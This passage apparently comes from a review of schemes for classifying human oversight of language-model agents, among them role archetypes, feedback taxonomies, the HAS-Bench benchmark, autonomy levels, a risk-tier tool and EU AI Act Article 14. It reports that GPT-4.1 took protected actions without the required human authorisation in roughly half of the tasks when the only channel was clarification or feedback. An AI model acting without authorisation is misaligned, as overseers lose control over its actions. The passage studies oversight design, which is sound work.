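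### Seventeen roles for the model

Chappidi and colleagues classify what the model does for the human instead of how much the human controls. They collected 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a language model supported a human decision, most often in medicine, and left out systems designed to bypass human judgement. They found 17 recurring roles, or "archetypes", which fall roughly into five groups:

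| What the model contributes | Archetypes |
|---|---|
| An answer | Role taker (answers as, say, a radiologist), model (predicts an outcome from data), criteria applicator (applies guidelines), user aligner (fits the user's preferences), judge (rates another model's output) |
| Information | Communicator, explainer, knowledge checker |
| Help with reasoning | Decision scaffolder (breaks a decision into steps), implicit reasoner (raises considerations but withholds the answer), formalizer (turns a problem into variables and constraints), data processor |
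| A challenge | Second opinion, alternative perspectives, counterargument, minority opinion |
| Agreement within a group | Consensus generator |

Of the 113 papers, 48 combined at least two of these. The most common pair was a model making a prediction and then explaining it.

Chappidi and colleagues tested whether the choice of role matters by writing prompts for several of the archetypes and comparing GPT-4o's answers. They gave the model 100 radiology reports and asked about evidence of a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism). Half the reports came from patients who had one. The researchers had removed every report that mentioned an embolism by name, which left mostly difficult cases.

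When GPT-4o judged another AI's prediction, it was right about 95% of the reports when told the prediction was "positive" and 87% when told it was "negative". These were the highest and lowest scores in the experiment, although the two questions are logically the same. The paper reports no significant difference between the two versions (p = 0.77), but its test compares how many reports each version called positive (49 and 51), and those totals can be similar even when the answers differ. The published figures imply that the two versions disagreed on 12 reports, and that the version told "negative" was wrong about ten of them.

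In the second-opinion role, the prompt included a doctor's verdict. For six reports, GPT-4o agreed with the verdict both when it was positive and when it was negative. It missed ten of the 50 clots when told that a doctor had found none, and five when told that the doctor had found one. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should probably leave the doctor's verdict out of the prompt.

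The experiment used one model with one set of prompts, and no clinician took part. It shows that the assigned role can change the model's answers, but not how those answers would affect a clinician's decisions.

In the website example, the lead agent is a decision scaffolder when it divides up the repair, an explainer when it tells the developer what it thinks is wrong, and a communicator when it summarizes the pull request for the colleague. The automated check is a criteria applicator. These labels describe fairly well what each person receives, but they leave out that the colleague can refuse the merge and the developer can stop the run.

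### Feedback before, during and after the run

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which people give agents information, feedback or control. It classifies feedback by type, granularity and timing. The type can be evaluative (a rating or a choice between outputs), corrective (a direct edit), guidance (an instruction, critique or demonstration) or implicit (something the agent infers from what the user does). Feedback can concern the whole output or a particular part, and it can come before, during or after the task.

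The developer's original request is guidance for the whole task, given in advance. An interruption to say that the agent is searching last month's logs is guidance about one step, given during the run. The colleague's rewrite of a line in the pull request is detailed, corrective feedback that comes late. The survey also separates live exchanges, like the interruption, from those where a reply can wait, like the review. This distinction is useful because a delay does little harm in a review but can make an interruption worthless.

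However, the three categories don't cover whether the agent has to obey the feedback. A colleague who rejects the pull request and a customer who rates the repaired website two stars out of five both give an evaluative judgement of the whole output after the task, but only the colleague's judgement keeps the change out of the shared code. Zou and colleagues list taking control as one of the things humans contribute, but their classification of feedback doesn't distinguish these cases.

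### Humans as nodes in a graph

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents humans and agents as nodes in the same graph, each with a role, permissions and a limit on what it can see. Each link specifies how one participant may act on another, such as by delegating work, supervising it or intervening. People take part through three channels. Clarification supplies missing information, feedback evaluates or corrects an output, and control approves, blocks or takes over an action. Either the human or the agent can start an exchange.

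A graph of the website example would link the developer to the lead agent and the lead agent to its subordinates, but it would not link either human to the agent that searches the logs. It would show that both humans depend on the lead agent's account of the logs. If the lead agent misreads a result, the developer can interrupt and the colleague can refuse the merge, but neither has the information to know that they should.

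The benchmark that accompanies this framework has 397 tasks in six areas, including airline bookings, programming and bargaining. It sets the level of human participation using the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2025 for judging how far workers' tasks should be automated. The scale runs from A1, where the agent works alone, through A3, an equal partnership, to A5, where the human drives the work throughout. Wu and colleagues tested five models that are now old, with GPT-4.1 playing the humans.

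Moving from A1 to A3 raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 8.4 percentage points across models and areas, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4.1 went from 13% to 67% on research tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, gained nothing because it couldn't use the help.

Some of this improvement comes from the design of the tasks, since in many of them the simulated human has information that an agent working alone can't get. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of that information than for the value of human judgement or supervision.

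The single-channel experiments are more informative. In 35 tasks, a protected action needed a human's authorisation. GPT-4.1 respected this requirement in 51% of these tasks with only the clarification channel, 54% with only feedback, and 100% with only control. With all three channels, it did so in 97%, or all but one. Most definitions count a person who only answers an agent's questions as "involved", but that involvement did little to stop the agent from acting without permission.

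Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 at A4 on programming and research tasks, with the simulated human volunteering relevant information at a fixed point instead of waiting for a question. The agent solved 27 tasks that it had failed at A3 but failed 13 that it had solved there, in some cases because the information came too early or distracted it. Each task had only one run, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

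The human's personality could affect performance more than the level does. When Wu and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 at A3 and changed only the simulated human's personality, the success rate in bargaining differed by 63 points between the best and worst of three personalities. Moving from A1 to A3 had raised it by only 26 points. Two systems with identical graphs and levels may therefore perform very differently with different users.

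### Levels of authority in software engineering

The newest of these schemes, from *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, September 2026), bases its levels on four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, splitting it into subtasks, starting new tasks, and changing the collaboration itself, including who takes part. An agent at AL0, a passive tool, has none of these. At AL1 it may make suggestions, at AL2 it carries out assigned tasks, and at AL3 it may also split tasks and start new ones within its assignment. At AL4 it may reorganise the collaboration while humans oversee it.

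This scheme partly addresses the problem that one agent may need several levels, because an agent's level depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration. In Hasan and colleagues' example, a team of agents helps write and rank software requirements. The developer and quality-assurance agents are at AL1 while they comment on another agent's draft, then move to AL2 when each produces its own ranking.

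The two subordinate agents in the website example are at AL2. The lead agent splits up the work and starts subtasks, which suggests AL3. It also brings in two new agents, and changing who takes part is the authority that defines AL4. Yet it can't restart a mail server without the developer's approval. Four yes-or-no authorities can combine in 16 ways, and the five levels cover only four of them, because AL0 and AL1 both include none of the authorities. For example, no level fits an agent that may recruit helpers but not start other new work.

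Hasan and colleagues' metamodel can also record the approval rule as a constraint on a particular task, separately from the level. That would describe the example correctly, but the developer would then have to look at the constraint, not the level, to see which actions need approval.

Hasan and colleagues also relate their levels to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where AL2 corresponds to levels five and six. AL2 therefore includes both agents that wait for an absent developer's approval and agents that proceed without it. They call theirs a vision paper and leave testing for later.

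### What the schemes record

| Scheme | Which human | Over which agent | At what moment | With what authority | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels | Only whoever made the request, who may be an AI | The agent that received it | Roughly, such as during planning or when the agent is stuck | Yes, but not for which actions | Partly, such as a plan or an activity log |
| 17 archetypes | The person deciding, with little further detail | The model that helps them | Sometimes, as when a counterargument follows a first decision | Only how far the model decides | What kind of help the model gives |
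| Feedback survey | How many people, and how much they contribute | How many agents, and how they communicate | Before, during or after the task | Not whether the feedback is binding | How it travels, but not what each person sees |
| HAS-Bench | Each person separately | Each link separately | What triggers an exchange | Permissions and channels | What each participant can see |
| AL0 to AL4 | Any participant, human or AI | Through the structure of the team | For each task | Four kinds | Which documents each task uses |

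HAS-Bench records the most detail, but its graph describes one system and doesn't sort systems into a few types. An official who wants to know whether one company's agents have more freedom than another's would have to compare two diagrams. Giving each system a single level makes that comparison easy by leaving out most of what the diagrams contain.

No column in the table covers $d$. A colleague who has just started work and one who has already approved fifty pull requests that day would have the same place in every scheme if they had the same authority and information.

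### Several scales and little agreement

The scales also use the same labels for different levels of autonomy. An A1 agent in HAS-Bench works without any human, whereas the simulated trading agent at A1 in ACCA could only propose practice orders for a human to approve. At L1 in Weber and Taneja's apprentice scheme, an agent's outputs take effect once a human approves them, which is closer to L4 than to L1 on Feng and colleagues' scale. If a company reports running "level 1 agents" without naming the scale, readers can tell little about how much autonomy those agents have.

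Researchers also disagree about what the levels measure. Feng and colleagues measure how much independence the developer designed into the agent, while Hasan and colleagues measure its authority. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance. A capable agent that must ask before every command has high autonomy in this last sense and low autonomy in the other two. Lassiter and Bent add that "AI agent" has no standard definition, and that people use the term both for a system that calls a tool and for one that pursues a goal over many steps.

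Some of this variety is reasonable, because a hospital choosing between a second opinion and a counterargument has a different problem from a company deciding who can restart its servers, and one scheme may never suit both. But even a scheme with a single purpose needs some validation. Independent people should put the same system in the same class, and the class should predict something useful, such as how many harmful actions get through. Wu and colleagues come closest to this kind of validation because they measured results at different levels, but they tested only three of the five levels and used simulated humans.

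Other groups have begun to adopt the five levels without waiting for such evidence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses them in a tool that helps organisations sort their agents by risk. L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. The tool also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its access to other systems, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier.

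The five levels have little effect on the risk tier. Any score of 2 already makes an agent medium-risk, so L3 or L4 can raise the tier only for an agent that scores 1 on all twelve dimensions. One of those dimensions is autonomy, where a 1 means that a human must be in the loop for every action, which hardly describes an L3 or L4 agent. L5 makes an agent high-risk, but so does a 3 for autonomy. In one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations, an autocomplete tool at L1 is rated medium-risk because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

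A system with several agents gets the highest risk tier of any agent in it. If the agent that changes the code can also reach the live website, the whole system might be high-risk, including the agent that only reads logs. This caution is sensible because one agent can pass its mistakes to the others. The rule calls for the company to apply stricter controls, but it doesn't specify whether the developer or the colleague should exercise them.

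### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight without adopting any of these scales. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

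- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

This list of abilities generally doesn't specify when a human must use them or whether the system has to wait. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a surveillance camera, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this requirement for some police and border work. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the organisation chooses them.

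These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

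The agents that repair the website would normally fall outside Article 14, but a similar team that the company used to rank job applicants would fall within it. A recruiter could then approve every rejection, or watch the rankings and step in when one looks wrong. Article 14 could allow either arrangement, provided the oversight was effective. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it provides very little oversight, despite having the power to override the system.
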